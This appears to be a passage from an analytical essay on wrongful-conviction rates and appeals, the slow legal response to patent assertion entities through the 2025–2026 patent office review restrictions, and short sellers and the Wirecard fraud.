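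The estimate that 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death are innocent assumes that those who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay, which is not quite right. Judges and governors may reduce a sentence because they doubt the prisoner's guilt, so people who leave death row alive are probably more likely than average to be innocent. People who are executed are probably less likely to be. When Gross and colleagues assumed that people who left alive had twice the average chance of exoneration and people who were executed had none, their estimate rose to 4.4 percent. If a tenth of the exonerated people were guilty, the 4.1 percent estimate would fall to 3.7 percent. But the estimate treats innocent people who are never exonerated as guilty, so the true rate is more likely to be above 4.1 percent than below it.

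*Innocents Convicted* (Risinger, 2007) studied a narrower group, people sentenced to death for rape-murders from 1982 to 1989. DNA had cleared 11 of them. Risinger used a sample of 406 cases to estimate how many death sentences involved rape, then counted only the two-thirds of those rape cases in which a DNA test could be expected to give a result. This produced a minimum error rate of 3.3 percent, compared with about 2.2 percent if he had counted them all. He put the likely maximum at around 5 percent, but these estimates are fragile because they rest on only 11 people.

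These studies rely on prisoners who found someone to take up their cases. For *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (2012), Roman, Walsh and colleagues instead examined old evidence from more than 700 Virginia felony convictions between 1973 and 1987. DNA ruled out the convicted person in 5 percent of homicide and sexual assault cases, according to the Washington Examiner. For sexual assault alone, the figure was 8 to 15 percent.

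Those figures are less certain than they look. The Death Penalty Information Center (2012) notes that two-thirds of the cases gave no clear result, and that other evidence might still have pointed to some of the people whom DNA excluded. For example, a woman may have had a consenting partner shortly before the attack, or there may have been two attackers. *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987* describes a reanalysis that used public files from more than 50 Virginia circuit courts to supply some of the missing context.

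Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway anonymously surveyed people entering a state prison system and estimated that 6 percent of their convictions were wrongful. The rate ranged from 2 percent for drunk driving to 40 percent for rape. Most prisoners said they were guilty, which suggests that many answered honestly, and the researchers estimated that only about 2 percent made false or implausible claims of innocence. The figure for rape is hard to believe, because men convicted of rape may be unwilling to admit guilt even anonymously, and some may wrongly think that the victim consented.

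| Source | Convictions covered | Method | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Death sentences, 1973–2004 | Exonerations, adjusted for people who left death row | 4.1% |
| Risinger | Death sentences for rape-murder, 1982–1989 | DNA exonerations | 3.3% to about 5% |
| Roman and colleagues | Virginia sexual assaults, 1973–1987 | DNA tests on old evidence | 8% to 15% |
| Loeffler and colleagues | State prisoners, many crimes | Anonymous survey | 6% |

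The estimates cover different crimes, so they should not be averaged. According to *Wrongful Convictions*, a research review from the U.S. Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, most research puts the rate for all convictions below 5 percent. For serious violent crimes, a few percent seems a reasonable estimate. Nobody really knows the rate for the routine guilty pleas that make up most convictions.

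### How innocent people fared on appeal

Nearly all the people in Garrett's study had gone to trial, and many had appealed before DNA cleared them. Courts had given written reasons in 133 of their cases. Garrett set aside the death penalty cases, in which reversals are common, and paired each of the remaining 121 with a randomly chosen case from the same state and period that involved the same charges but no DNA testing.

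The people whom DNA later cleared won new trials in 11 cases, or 9 percent, and the comparison group won them in 12, or 10 percent. If appeals courts were good at recognizing innocence, the people later cleared should have won more often.

This is weaker evidence against appeals than it appears. With so few reversals, the true rates could differ by several percentage points in either direction. Some people in the comparison group may also have been innocent. An innocent person who won an appeal and went free did not need a DNA test, so the study leaves out some of the appeals courts' successes. Judges do sometimes notice a bad case, and about half of the reversals in each group rested on problems with the evidence.

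Court opinions referred to the guilt of half of the 133 innocent people and, in 13 cases, called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". Before DNA testing, 16 people asked for a new trial under state law because they had new evidence of innocence, but none succeeded.

### Why appeals miss factual errors

An appeals court generally asks whether the trial was lawful and whether any legal error mattered. It leaves the question of who committed the crime to the jury, with good reason, since the jurors watched the witnesses and the appeals judges have only a transcript. A convicted person who argues that the evidence was too weak must therefore show that no rational juror could have found guilt, even when all the evidence is read in the prosecution's favor. Testimony from a confident but mistaken eyewitness is usually enough to defeat this argument. Sixty people in Garrett's study made it, and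 only one won a reversal that lasted.

The second obstacle is the harmless-error rule, which lets a court uphold a conviction despite a legal mistake. For most constitutional errors, the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the mistake did not contribute to the verdict. Without a rule like this, courts would have to repeat trials over trivial mistakes. But judges often look at how strong the rest of the evidence was, and in these cases that evidence was wrong too. Courts agreed that 21 of the 133 people had a valid complaint but denied them relief because they considered the error harmless. In Larry Holdren's case, a federal appeals court excused false testimony about hair even though early DNA tests had already excluded him as the source.

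Limits on new evidence make wrong convictions hard to overturn. Many states set short deadlines for presenting it, and the Supreme Court has never clearly held that innocence alone entitles a prisoner to a new trial. Courts can also rely on disputed evidence to refuse a test that might disprove it. A Pennsylvania court refused to let Bruce Godschalk test DNA because he had confessed and given details of the crimes that were not public. The DNA later showed that he was innocent. Most states now have laws on testing after conviction, but the Innocence Project says that nearly half still impose procedural barriers, and testing can cost $5,000 to $50,000 a case.

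Earl Washington's case shows how one piece of false evidence can defeat several checks. Washington, an intellectually disabled man, confessed to a Virginia murder and was sentenced to death. A federal appeals court stressed that he had supplied accurate details of the crime "without prompting". DNA later cleared him, so he must have learned those details from somebody else, and in 2006 a federal jury found that a police investigator had fabricated the confession. The trial and the appeals were not independent safeguards, because both relied on that confession. Rost fears a similar problem in AI oversight.

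### Would a stronger defense have helped?

The National Registry of Exonerations records exonerations whether or not they involved DNA evidence. Legal Reader's *Exoneration Takes Years in Some States and Months in Others* describes an analysis of more than 3,700 of them from 1989 through July 2026. By April 2026 the registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest number in any of its annual reports since 2013, though it expects to find more from that year. The annual count is a poor measure of whether courts are improving. In 2022, for example, 99 drug cases from one Illinois county inflated the total.

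The most recent detailed breakdown covers the 147 exonerations of 2024, and one case can have several causes. MSUToday (2025) reports that perjury or false accusation played a part in 72 percent, official misconduct in 71 percent, mistaken identification in 26 percent and false confessions in 15 percent. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* states that inadequate legal defense contributed to 33 percent and bad forensic evidence to 29 percent. Together the 147 people lost 1,980 years, an average of more than 13 years each.

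A weak defense was therefore a recognized factor in about a third of the cases. Cases in which one side withheld evidence are harder to count, because "official misconduct" also includes lying under oath and forcing confessions. Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026) reports a count by the Death Penalty Information Center in which prosecutors had withheld evidence favorable to the defense in 35 percent of the reversed convictions or sentences. Both problems are failures of parity between the two sides. At most 29 percent of the 2024 exonerations involved neither official misconduct nor an inadequate defense. Equal opponents would not necessarily have prevented the rest, because even a skilled lawyer may fail to expose a police officer who lies well.

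Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79 percent of the people in Garrett's study of DNA cases, and many of those witnesses were sincere. Cross-examination works poorly on someone who honestly believes a false memory. Forensic evidence, which courts have often admitted without good proof that it was reliable, helped convict 57 percent. Money might have made more difference here, since Garrett's preliminary review found only two trials in which the defense had its own forensic expert.

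The best way to separate these explanations is to compare innocent people who were convicted with innocent people who escaped conviction, as Gould et al. (2013) did. False confessions were about equally common in both groups, so they probably help get innocent people charged but do not explain why some are then convicted. The factors that did distinguish the wrongful convictions included a weak defense and evidence withheld by prosecutors. Gould et al. also blame tunnel vision, in which police and prosecutors settle on a suspect and discount evidence that does not fit.

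A more equal contest would probably have prevented a substantial share of these convictions, but the data do not support a precise number. The National Institute of Justice (2012) notes that the Virginia study did not examine whether defendants had appointed or privately hired lawyers. Equally matched sides would still miss some errors, including errors made by AI. For example, if both sides trust a face-matching program and it is wrong, two equally good lawyers may never think to question it.

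### The comparison that is missing

Defenders of the adversarial process can fairly ask what these rates should be compared with. Every way of deciding guilt produces some errors, and a rule that protected more innocent defendants would usually free more guilty ones. They can also point out that most American convictions happen without a trial. An innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence has had neither cross-examination nor a jury. The Innocence Project found that 11 percent of its clients in a group of more than 300 DNA exonerations had pleaded guilty.

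No estimate for inquisitorial systems is comparable to the 4.1 percent figure. Continental Europe has fewer known exonerations, which could mean that courts there make fewer errors or just that fewer people look for them. Individual cases show that judges who investigate can also develop tunnel vision. In the Outreau affair in France, an investigating judge built a large child abuse case on accusations that were partly invented. A court convicted ten people in 2004. Six of them appealed, and a new court reheard the evidence and acquitted all six in 2005.

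Such an appeal can catch errors that an American one would probably leave alone, but it does not always. In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of killing patients, partly because of faulty statistics about how often she was on duty when people died. The appeals court reconsidered the facts and convicted her of more murders than the first court had. She was cleared in 2010. Reopening the facts seems to help most when the court receives new information. The Outreau appeal heard new testimony and a changed account from the main accuser, while de Berk's judges kept relying on mistaken experts.

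### What this means for civil disputes

These percentages can't be applied to civil cases. Gross and colleagues warn against extending their estimate even to other crimes, because police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary. Criminal courts also try hard to avoid convicting the innocent, even if that means letting some guilty people go, while the civil standard of proof treats a wrong verdict for either side as equally bad. Even a perfectly careful jury will often be wrong in close civil cases.

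A criminal defendant who cannot afford a lawyer is entitled to one in serious cases, and prosecutors must hand over favorable evidence without being asked. The bakery gets neither protection in its contract dispute, though it can demand far more through discovery than most criminal defendants can. The lack of these protections raises the risk of a wrong result and broader discovery lowers it, but contract disputes have no equivalent of DNA testing to show which matters more.

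Factual errors are hard to correct in civil cases too. Civil appeals courts also defer to juries, excuse harmless errors and refuse new evidence. Under Federal Rule 60, a party has at most a year after judgment to ask the trial court to reopen a case because of newly discovered evidence or an opponent's fraud. A bakery that learned of the hidden thermostat test eighteen months after judgment would have to prove something close to a fraud on the court itself, which judges rarely find.

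## How the law adapted to patent assertion entities, and how long it took

Courts seldom reopen a case that a party won by hiding evidence, but judges and legislators can change the rules so that the same tactic is less rewarding next time. One of the longest American tests of this approach involves patent assertion entities, which demand payment on patents but make no products.

### Why a weak patent can pay

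A patent lets its owner sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission. Suppose one of these firms buys a patent on setting an oven's temperature from a phone, then sues an oven manufacturer and 29 other companies with nearly identical complaints. The manufacturer's engineers know that somebody published the idea before the inventor applied for the patent. Proving this in court would cost $600,000, and the firm offers to drop the suit for $150,000. The manufacturer pays, because the amount each side will accept depends on what it would still have to spend on the case as well as on the merits. If all 30 companies do the same, the firm collects $4.5 million on a patent that a court would have found invalid at trial.

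A manufacturer can often discourage a rival from suing by threatening to countersue. That threat is useless against a firm that sells no products and so infringes nobody's patents. The firm also has few documents to search, so discovery costs it little. If the manufacturer spends $600,000 to defeat the patent, the other 29 companies benefit without paying. The companies would save money by sharing the cost of one challenge, but each does better if somebody else pays for it.

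The best evidence on how the business works comes from *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), a study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. The FTC used its legal powers to get confidential records from 22 of these firms for 2009 to 2014. Eighteen were "Litigation PAEs", which typically sued and then settled soon afterward, as the appeals judge Douglas Ginsburg notes. They held fewer than ten patents each, and their licenses typically brought in less than $300,000, according to National Law Review. They signed 91 percent of the licenses in the study but earned about $800 million. The other four were "Portfolio PAEs", which raised money from investors and licensed hundreds or thousands of patents at a time, often without suing anyone. They signed 9 percent of the licenses and earned about $3.2 billion, so their average license was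 worth roughly 40 times as much.

The manufacturer's $150,000 settlement fits the pattern of Litigation PAEs. A 2015 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association found that defending even a small suit from such a firm cost about $300,000 through the end of discovery. Defendants paying to avoid legal bills would be expected to settle for less than that, but a low settlement doesn't prove this motive, because a valid patent on a minor feature might also be worth less than $300,000. Intellectual Ventures' *The FTC PAE Report* (2016), a response from one of the largest portfolio firms, calls the difference between Litigation and Portfolio PAEs the study's most important finding. The company had an obvious interest in the distinction, but the figures support it.

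### Estimates of the harm

James Bessen and Michael Meurer estimated in "The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes" (2014) that patent demands from firms that make no products cost their targets $29 billion in 2011. Their figure, the most quoted estimate of these costs, combines a survey of 82 companies with a database of lawsuits. Most of the defendants were small or medium-sized companies.

David Schwartz and Jay Kesan objected that the 82 companies were not a random sample, since Bessen and Meurer had found them through RPX, a business that sells protection against these suits. The estimate also counted individual inventors and universities along with firms that buy patents to assert them. Most importantly, much of the $29 billion consisted of payments to patent owners, not lawyers' fees, and patent law is meant to make companies pay when they use an invention covered by a valid patent. This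 last objection is right, and it means the figure cannot measure the loss to society, though it doesn't show that the companies owed the money.

"Patent Trolls: Evidence from Targeted Firms" (2019), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers, found that patent assertion entities sue companies with a lot of cash, even when the cash comes from a business unrelated to the patent. Suits by companies that make products did not follow this pattern. Any plaintiff prefers a defendant who can pay, but targeting cash from an unrelated business is harder to excuse, because that cash doesn't reflect what the defendant earned from the invention. The paper also found that companies that settled or lost cut their research spending afterward, compared with companies whose cases were dismissed.

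Some patent assertion entities send threatening letters but rarely sue. One of them, MPHJ, claimed that its patents covered scanning a document straight to email. It had letters sent to more than 16,000 small businesses, asking for about $1,000 per employee. Vermont outlawed bad-faith patent demands in 2013, and more than 30 states followed. In "Patent Trolls and Startup Employment" (2019), Ian Appel, Joan Farre-Mensa and Elena Simintzi used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effect. Employment at high-tech startups rose by about 4 percent after a state passed such a law. States choose when to legislate, so other policies adopted around the same time may account for part of the rise, but the study is better evidence of harm from these demands than a survey of defendants.

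### Do these firms help inventors?

Defenders of patent assertion entities give the example of an inventor whose idea a large company has copied. She can't afford a patent suit, and the company knows it. A patent assertion entity can buy her patent or sue in return for a share of the proceeds, so she gets some money and the company has a reason to negotiate with the next inventor. C4IP, an advocacy group for stronger patents, adds in its briefing *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) that investors back small companies partly because their patents can be sold if the business fails.

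That argument is good in principle, but it depends on how much of the money reaches inventors. Litigation PAEs did share royalties with the people who sold them patents, but Cohen and his co-authors looked for signs that a significant amount reached inventors and found none. David Abrams and colleagues used confidential records in "The Patent Troll: Benign Middleman or Stick-Up Artist?" (2019) and found that the firms buy mostly from small companies, and that later innovation drops in the fields where they buy. In their model, the firms encourage people to invent but discourage others from building on the inventions. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the infringing companies are innovators themselves.

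### Six changes between 2006 and 2017

The term "patent troll" spread after 2001, when Peter Detkin, then a lawyer at Intel, began using it. At the time, a patent owner who won in court could almost always get an injunction, an order to stop selling the product. In March 2006 the maker of the BlackBerry paid $612.5 million to NTP, a patent-holding company, to avoid a shutdown, even though the patent office was then rejecting NTP's patents.

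Two months later, in *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court held that to get an injunction, a winning patent owner must show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy. That is hard to show for a firm that only wants money. Christopher Seaman's 2016 study of later rulings found that patent assertion entities got an injunction in 16 percent of the cases where they asked for one, compared with 80 percent for other patent owners. The decision greatly reduced what a firm could demand by threatening a successful product. It did not reduce the cost of defending a lawsuit, and a patent owner could still ask the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to block imports.

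Congress addressed costs in the America Invents Act of 2011, with a provision that stopped plaintiffs from suing unrelated companies in a single case just because they had all allegedly infringed the same patent. The firm with the oven patent would now have to file 30 suits. Its filing fees would rise a little, but judges could still handle the cases together before trial. The number of suits then jumped. Christopher Cotropia, Kesan and Schwartz compared 2010 with 2012 and attributed most of the apparent increase to the new rule, which split the same dispute into more cases.

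The act's other main reform, inter partes review, mattered far more. Since September 2012, it has allowed a company to ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the patent office, to cancel a patent because earlier patents or publications show that the invention was not new or was obvious. Technically trained judges hear both sides, usually decide within a year of accepting a case, and require less proof of invalidity than a court does. The procedure also eases the problem of 30 defendants each waiting for another to challenge the patent, because a company such as Unified Patents can bring a challenge with money from many members. The Perryman Group, in a study that Unified Patents commissioned, estimated that these reviews saved more than $5 billion in direct costs from 2014 to 2024. Unified Patents has an interest in a high number, but some saving is likely whenever a cheaper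 procedure replaces a trial.

In 2014 the Supreme Court made it easier to invalidate software patents and to punish people who abuse them. *Alice v. CLS Bank* held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because a computer carries it out. A defendant could now ask a judge to reject such a patent before discovery, after spending perhaps a tenth of the cost of a full defense. In the first few years, courts rejected well over half of the patents that defendants challenged this way. In 2018 the Federal Circuit made early rulings harder to get when it held in *Berkheimer v. HP* that patentability sometimes depends on disputed facts.

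*Octane Fitness v. ICON* let judges award legal fees to the winner when the loser's case was unusually weak or the loser litigated unreasonably. Before that, a defendant normally had to prove both that the suit was baseless and that the plaintiff knew it. Judges granted more fee requests afterward, but the effect on nuisance suits was probably small. A defendant that settles for $150,000 has not won and so cannot seek fees, and one that wins may be unable to collect them because the plaintiff is a shell company without money.

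Plaintiffs had also been choosing their court. By 2015 more than 40 percent of American patent suits were in the Eastern District of Texas, where cases moved quickly and judges seldom ended them early. In *TC Heartland v. Kraft* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that a patent owner may sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it has infringed and has a regular place of business. Apple closed both of its stores in the Eastern District in 2019, apparently to avoid being sued there. By then the court's share of patent suits had fallen to about a tenth.

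Patent suits of all kinds fell from about 5,800 in 2015 to about 3,600 in 2018. The reforms overlapped too much to tell how much each contributed.

### How the patent office restricted its own reviews

The 2011 act bars the patent office's director from starting a review unless the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, but does not require the director to start one even then. For years the board's judges decided whether to start reviews. According to Baker Botts' *Estoppel Considerations In Post-Grant Proceedings* (2026), the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, added a step in March 2025 in which the director first decides whether to refuse a petition regardless of its merits. Director John Squires took over the whole decision in October 2025. He could refuse a petition because a court was already hearing the dispute, because the challenger had waited too long, or because the patent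 was old enough for its owner to have "settled expectations".

The effect was immediate. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) shows that the board accepted 82 percent of petitions in January 2025 and 19 percent that August. Challengers then filed 72 percent fewer petitions, down from 1,086 in the first nine months of 2025 to 307 in the same months of 2026. Unified files such petitions itself, but independent figures show the same fall. National Law Review's *PTAB Panels Regain Merits-Based Institution as Reexamination Filings Rise* reports that the office refused 56 percent of petitions in the 2026 fiscal year without reaching the merits. It accepted 77 percent of those it did examine, which suggests that many of the refused petitions also had merit, unless the director was mostly letting the stronger ones through.

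Even accepted petitions could still be refused. *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB* (Kass, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Squires had decided he should have refused 24 petitions he had already accepted. The courts have offered little help. Unified Patents points to *In re Motorola Solutions*, a November 2025 decision in which the Federal Circuit largely declined to review how the director uses this discretion.

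The patent office also had to deal with repeated petitions against the same patent. C4IP cites an office study in which 54 percent of petitions challenged a patent that other petitions also challenged. By another count, 56 percent of Apple's petitions challenged claims that Apple had challenged before. Each new petition forces the owner to pay for more experts and legal briefs. Some senators had warned in 2008 that a large manufacturer might use such reviews to drain small patent owners of money. So a procedure that Congress created against one costly tactic may have made another possible. The 54 percent figure overstates the abuse, though, because it includes petitions from separate companies that the owner has sued, and each of them has a fair claim to defend itself.

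Squires's office proposed in October 2025 to turn much of this policy into a formal rule. According to Mondaq's *Stakeholders Spar Over USPTO Proposal To Limit AIA Reviews*, the board would have to refuse a petition if a court or agency had already upheld the patent, or if a parallel case would probably reach the question first. A challenger would also have to give up the same kinds of argument in court. The proposal drew nearly 11,500 comments. It went to the White House for review in July 2026, and in mid-October supporters were still asking the administration to finalize it (McDermott 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). The restrictions in force therefore come from memos and individual decisions, which a new director could withdraw.

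Squires has already withdrawn part of them. In a memo of November 10, *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, Squires and Duffy (2026) let the board's judges decide again whether a challenge is strong enough. The director can still refuse a petition before it reaches the judges. He reports refusing 15 percent this way in September 2026, compared with about 60 percent in June 2025, and credits challengers with adapting to his policy. They have adapted partly by filing fewer petitions, so the lower rate does not mean that reviews are as easy to get as before. The judges must also now side with the patent owner if the evidence on a claim is evenly balanced at this first stage, as Mayer Brown's *USPTO Returns Merits-Based Institution Decisions To The PTAB* (2026) explains. Kass (2026), in *Squires' PTAB Handover May Have Limited Effect On Filings*, reports that patent lawyers doubt filings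 will change dramatically.

Many challengers have moved to an older procedure, ex parte reexamination. A company sends the patent office its evidence, and an examiner then reviews it with the patent owner alone, so the company that knows most about the earlier technology cannot answer the owner's arguments. Requests rose from 226 in the first half of 2025 to 594 in the first half of 2026. This increase has replaced only part of what challengers lost, since total challenges fell by 27 percent in the first nine months of 2026. In April 2026 the office began letting owners file up to 30 pages against a request before it decides whether to reexamine. Refusals have since risen from about 6 percent to about 14 percent, whether or not the owner files anything, so examiners seem to have become stricter overall.

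### Have the lawsuits come back?

The legal data company Lex Machina (2026) counted 4,547 patent suits in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and the most in ten years. In *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* (Davis, 2026), lawyers said the limits on review were a likely cause. But RPX's *NPE and OpCo Filings Increased for Second Year in a Row* shows that suits had begun rising in 2024, before the limits existed. Filings fell in early 2026, when reviews were hardest to get, and *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led To More Patent Litigation* (Phillips, O'Brien and Chagnon, 2026) found no surge through April.

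The number of suits by firms that make their money from patents has been similarly uneven. Unified Patents counted 507 in the second quarter of 2026 and 650 in the third, or 56 percent of all patent suits. Its count includes inventors and small companies that enforce their own patents, so it covers more than patent assertion entities. More than half of the 650 were in the Eastern District of Texas, which has recovered most of the patent cases it lost after *TC Heartland*. Plaintiffs can still sue many large companies there because those companies have offices or stores in the district, and they can sue a foreign company in any district.

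These counts may miss the main effect. If the oven manufacturer can no longer get a patent office review, the patent assertion firm can ask for $300,000 instead of $150,000 without filing more suits. Most settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much settlement amounts have risen.

### Measuring the delay

| Change | Years after 2001 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on injunctions (*eBay*) | 5 | In force |
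| Separate suits for unrelated defendants | 10 | In force, with little effect on costs |
| Patent office review | 11 | Available, but with 72 percent fewer petitions than a year earlier |
| Limits on software patents (*Alice*) | 13 | In force, though early rulings have been harder to get since 2018 |
| Easier fee awards (*Octane Fitness*) | 13 | In force |
| Limits on choice of court (*TC Heartland*) | 16 | In force, but East Texas has a third of all suits again |

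If people recognized the problem in 2001, the law took 11 years to produce an effective response to the cost of defense. Counting from 2006, when Justice Anthony Kennedy described the industry in his *eBay* opinion, it took six years, which is still long for a company that has to answer a complaint in 21 days. The most important reform then became much less effective over about seven months in 2025.

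Plaintiffs acted faster than Congress. Alan Albright became a federal judge in Waco, Texas, in September 2018 and openly invited patent cases. By 2021, his district was receiving nearly a quarter of the country's patent suits. In July 2022, the district's chief judge responded by assigning Waco's patent cases at random among a dozen judges, and filings there fell. The law can sometimes respond within a few years, at least when one official can act alone. Squires could restrict reviews so quickly for the same reason.

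People who think the reviews hurt small inventors would call the 2025 restrictions another useful adaptation. Even on their view, the law allowed expensive abuse for more than a decade, first by patent assertion entities and then by large companies filing repeat challenges. The law showed some resilience, because courts and Congress eventually found measures that worked and suits fell. But it mostly responded slowly, which gives little reason to hope that it will respond in time to a party that changes tactics in months.

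AI could make the same business more profitable by finding products to accuse of infringement and drafting the complaints. It could also help the oven manufacturer find the old publication that defeats the patent. That would save money only if a judge or the patent office considered the publication before the manufacturer's legal bills passed $150,000.

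## Short sellers as fraud detectors and the Wirecard case

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, then profits if the price falls, so an investor who discovers that a company is lying about its finances has an incentive to expose it. The investor can act the same afternoon, whereas patent reform took years because it required judges and legislators to act.

### How a short seller makes and loses money

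Suppose the oven manufacturer's shares trade at $50, and an investor discovers that the company has invented a third of its sales. She borrows 10,000 shares through a broker and sells them for $500,000. If the fraud comes out and the price falls to $20, she buys 10,000 shares for $200,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $300,000 before costs.

While she waits, the lender charges a fee, which may be under 1 percent a year for a large company's shares but can exceed 20 percent when many people want to borrow them. At 20 percent, she pays $100,000 a year while the price stays at $50, so she earns nothing if the fraud takes three years to come out. She also owes the lender any dividends, and the lender can usually demand the shares back at any time.

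A rising price is more dangerous. American rules normally require her to leave the $500,000 in her account and add $250,000 of her own. After that, the account must hold at least 130 percent of what it would cost to buy the shares back. Once the price passes about $57.70, her broker will ask for more money. If she can't provide it, the broker will buy the shares back at a loss, and she won't profit if the company collapses a month later. At $75, her whole $250,000 is gone.

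Fraud makes such a rise more likely, because a company that invents profits appears to be growing. Shares in Wirecard, a German payments company, rose from about €40 in early 2016 to about €190 in September 2018. Someone who sold €1 million of the shares short at €40 would have been right about the company, but would have been down about €3.75 million when the price reached €190.

Many short sellers therefore publish what they find. In "How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?" (2016), Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian found that small investors can avoid the cost of waiting by persuading a company's shareholders to sell. These activist short sellers reveal the truth sooner when they are right, but they can also profit from a false report if enough people briefly believe it.

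### Do short sellers find fraud?

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts. Short interest, the amount of a company's stock that investors have sold short, rose above its expected level and kept rising over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct. It rose most when the misconduct was severe. When there was more short selling, the fraud came out sooner and the company's share price was less inflated in the meantime.

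This is good evidence that short sellers recognize trouble early, but weaker evidence that they speed up its discovery, because they may prefer frauds that are already close to collapse. The study also could not include frauds that nobody caught.

Short sellers seem to be well informed in general. *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) found that heavily shorted stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004 underperformed lightly shorted ones by an average of 1.16 percent over the next 20 trading days. Most of the heavily shorted companies were presumably overpriced rather than dishonest.

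In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, journalists 13 percent, regulators from outside finance 13 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7 percent. They credited short sellers directly with only a few cases. This is compatible with Karpoff and Lou's findings if short sellers often trade on a suspicion and leave a journalist or analyst to make it public.

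Money also influenced whether employees came forward. In health care, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny. Suppose 9% of those clients were then found to have committed fraud, compared with 3% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, and the closer scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, then normal scrutiny was catching one fraud in three.

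The real data gave about that answer, which implies that roughly 10 percent of large American public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. Normal scrutiny catches a larger share of fraud than this suggests if Andersen's clients were less honest than others, and a smaller share if their new auditors missed some frauds. Either way, much of the fraud seems to have escaped notice even though short sellers were free to bet against nearly all of these companies.

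### Twelve years of warnings about Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments, at first largely for pornography and gambling websites. It later reported large profits from "third-party partners", companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that supposedly handled payments on its behalf.

In 2008, an official of a German shareholders' association criticized Wirecard's accounts. Wirecard hired the accounting firm EY to investigate, and EY became its regular auditor the following year. German authorities prosecuted two of Wirecard's critics, who had bet against the shares without disclosing it. They deserved punishment for that, but the case may also have led officials to see the company's critics as market manipulators.

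The *Financial Times* journalist Dan McCrum began a series called "House of Wirecard" in April 2015, pointing out inconsistencies in the company's accounts. That November, a research firm, J Capital, reported that Wirecard's business in Asia looked much smaller than the company claimed. In February 2016, two short sellers using the name Zatarra published a long report accusing Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. The shares fell sharply, then recovered. BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated the short sellers for possible market manipulation, and Munich prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. One of the short sellers, Matthew Earl, has said that private investigators followed him and hackers targeted him.

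Better evidence came from inside the company, where a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office had collected documents about suspicious transactions. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a senior finance executive in that office was suspected of forging contracts. Singapore's police raided the office in February. A reporter later visited the address of one supposed partner in the Philippines and found a retired seaman's home.

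BaFin's response protected Wirecard. On February 18, 2019, it banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in the company for two months, something it had never done for a single stock. It said market confidence was at risk. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, more than two months after Wirecard had gone bankrupt.

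In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that many of the customers behind Wirecard's profits were invented. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that most of the profits from 2016 to 2018 were real, partly because the third-party partners would not cooperate. On June 18, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from accounts in Asia. The documents for those accounts turned out to be forged, and the company was insolvent a week later, as Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* recounts.

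*Kurier* puts the loss to some 50,000 shareholders at €24 billion. That is roughly what Wirecard was worth at its 2018 peak, and about twice what its shares were worth on the eve of the announcement. Many of these shareholders bought after the *Financial Times* had published its first doubts, so a quicker response would have saved them a great deal of money.

### How Wirecard turned the authorities against its critics

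Wirecard itself supplied the story that led to the short-selling ban. Its lawyer told Munich prosecutors that short sellers were planning another attack and that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin, which imposed the ban within days. Wirecard did not have to prove its story to a neutral decision-maker, and the people it accused had no chance to answer. Investors could easily read the ban as a sign that the regulator had investigated the allegations and believed the company.

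The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's market regulator, reviewed the German authorities' work in November 2020. Germany had split the checking of company accounts between BaFin and a private panel. The panel could examine a company only if the company cooperated, while BaFin could step in with legal powers if it doubted the panel's result. ESMA found that the two disagreed about which should handle suspected fraud, and that the panel should have examined Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018 sooner. It also criticized BaFin for knowing too little about its employees' shareholdings and for its closeness to the finance ministry. ESMA had itself approved the short-selling ban in 2019, so it was not a detached observer.

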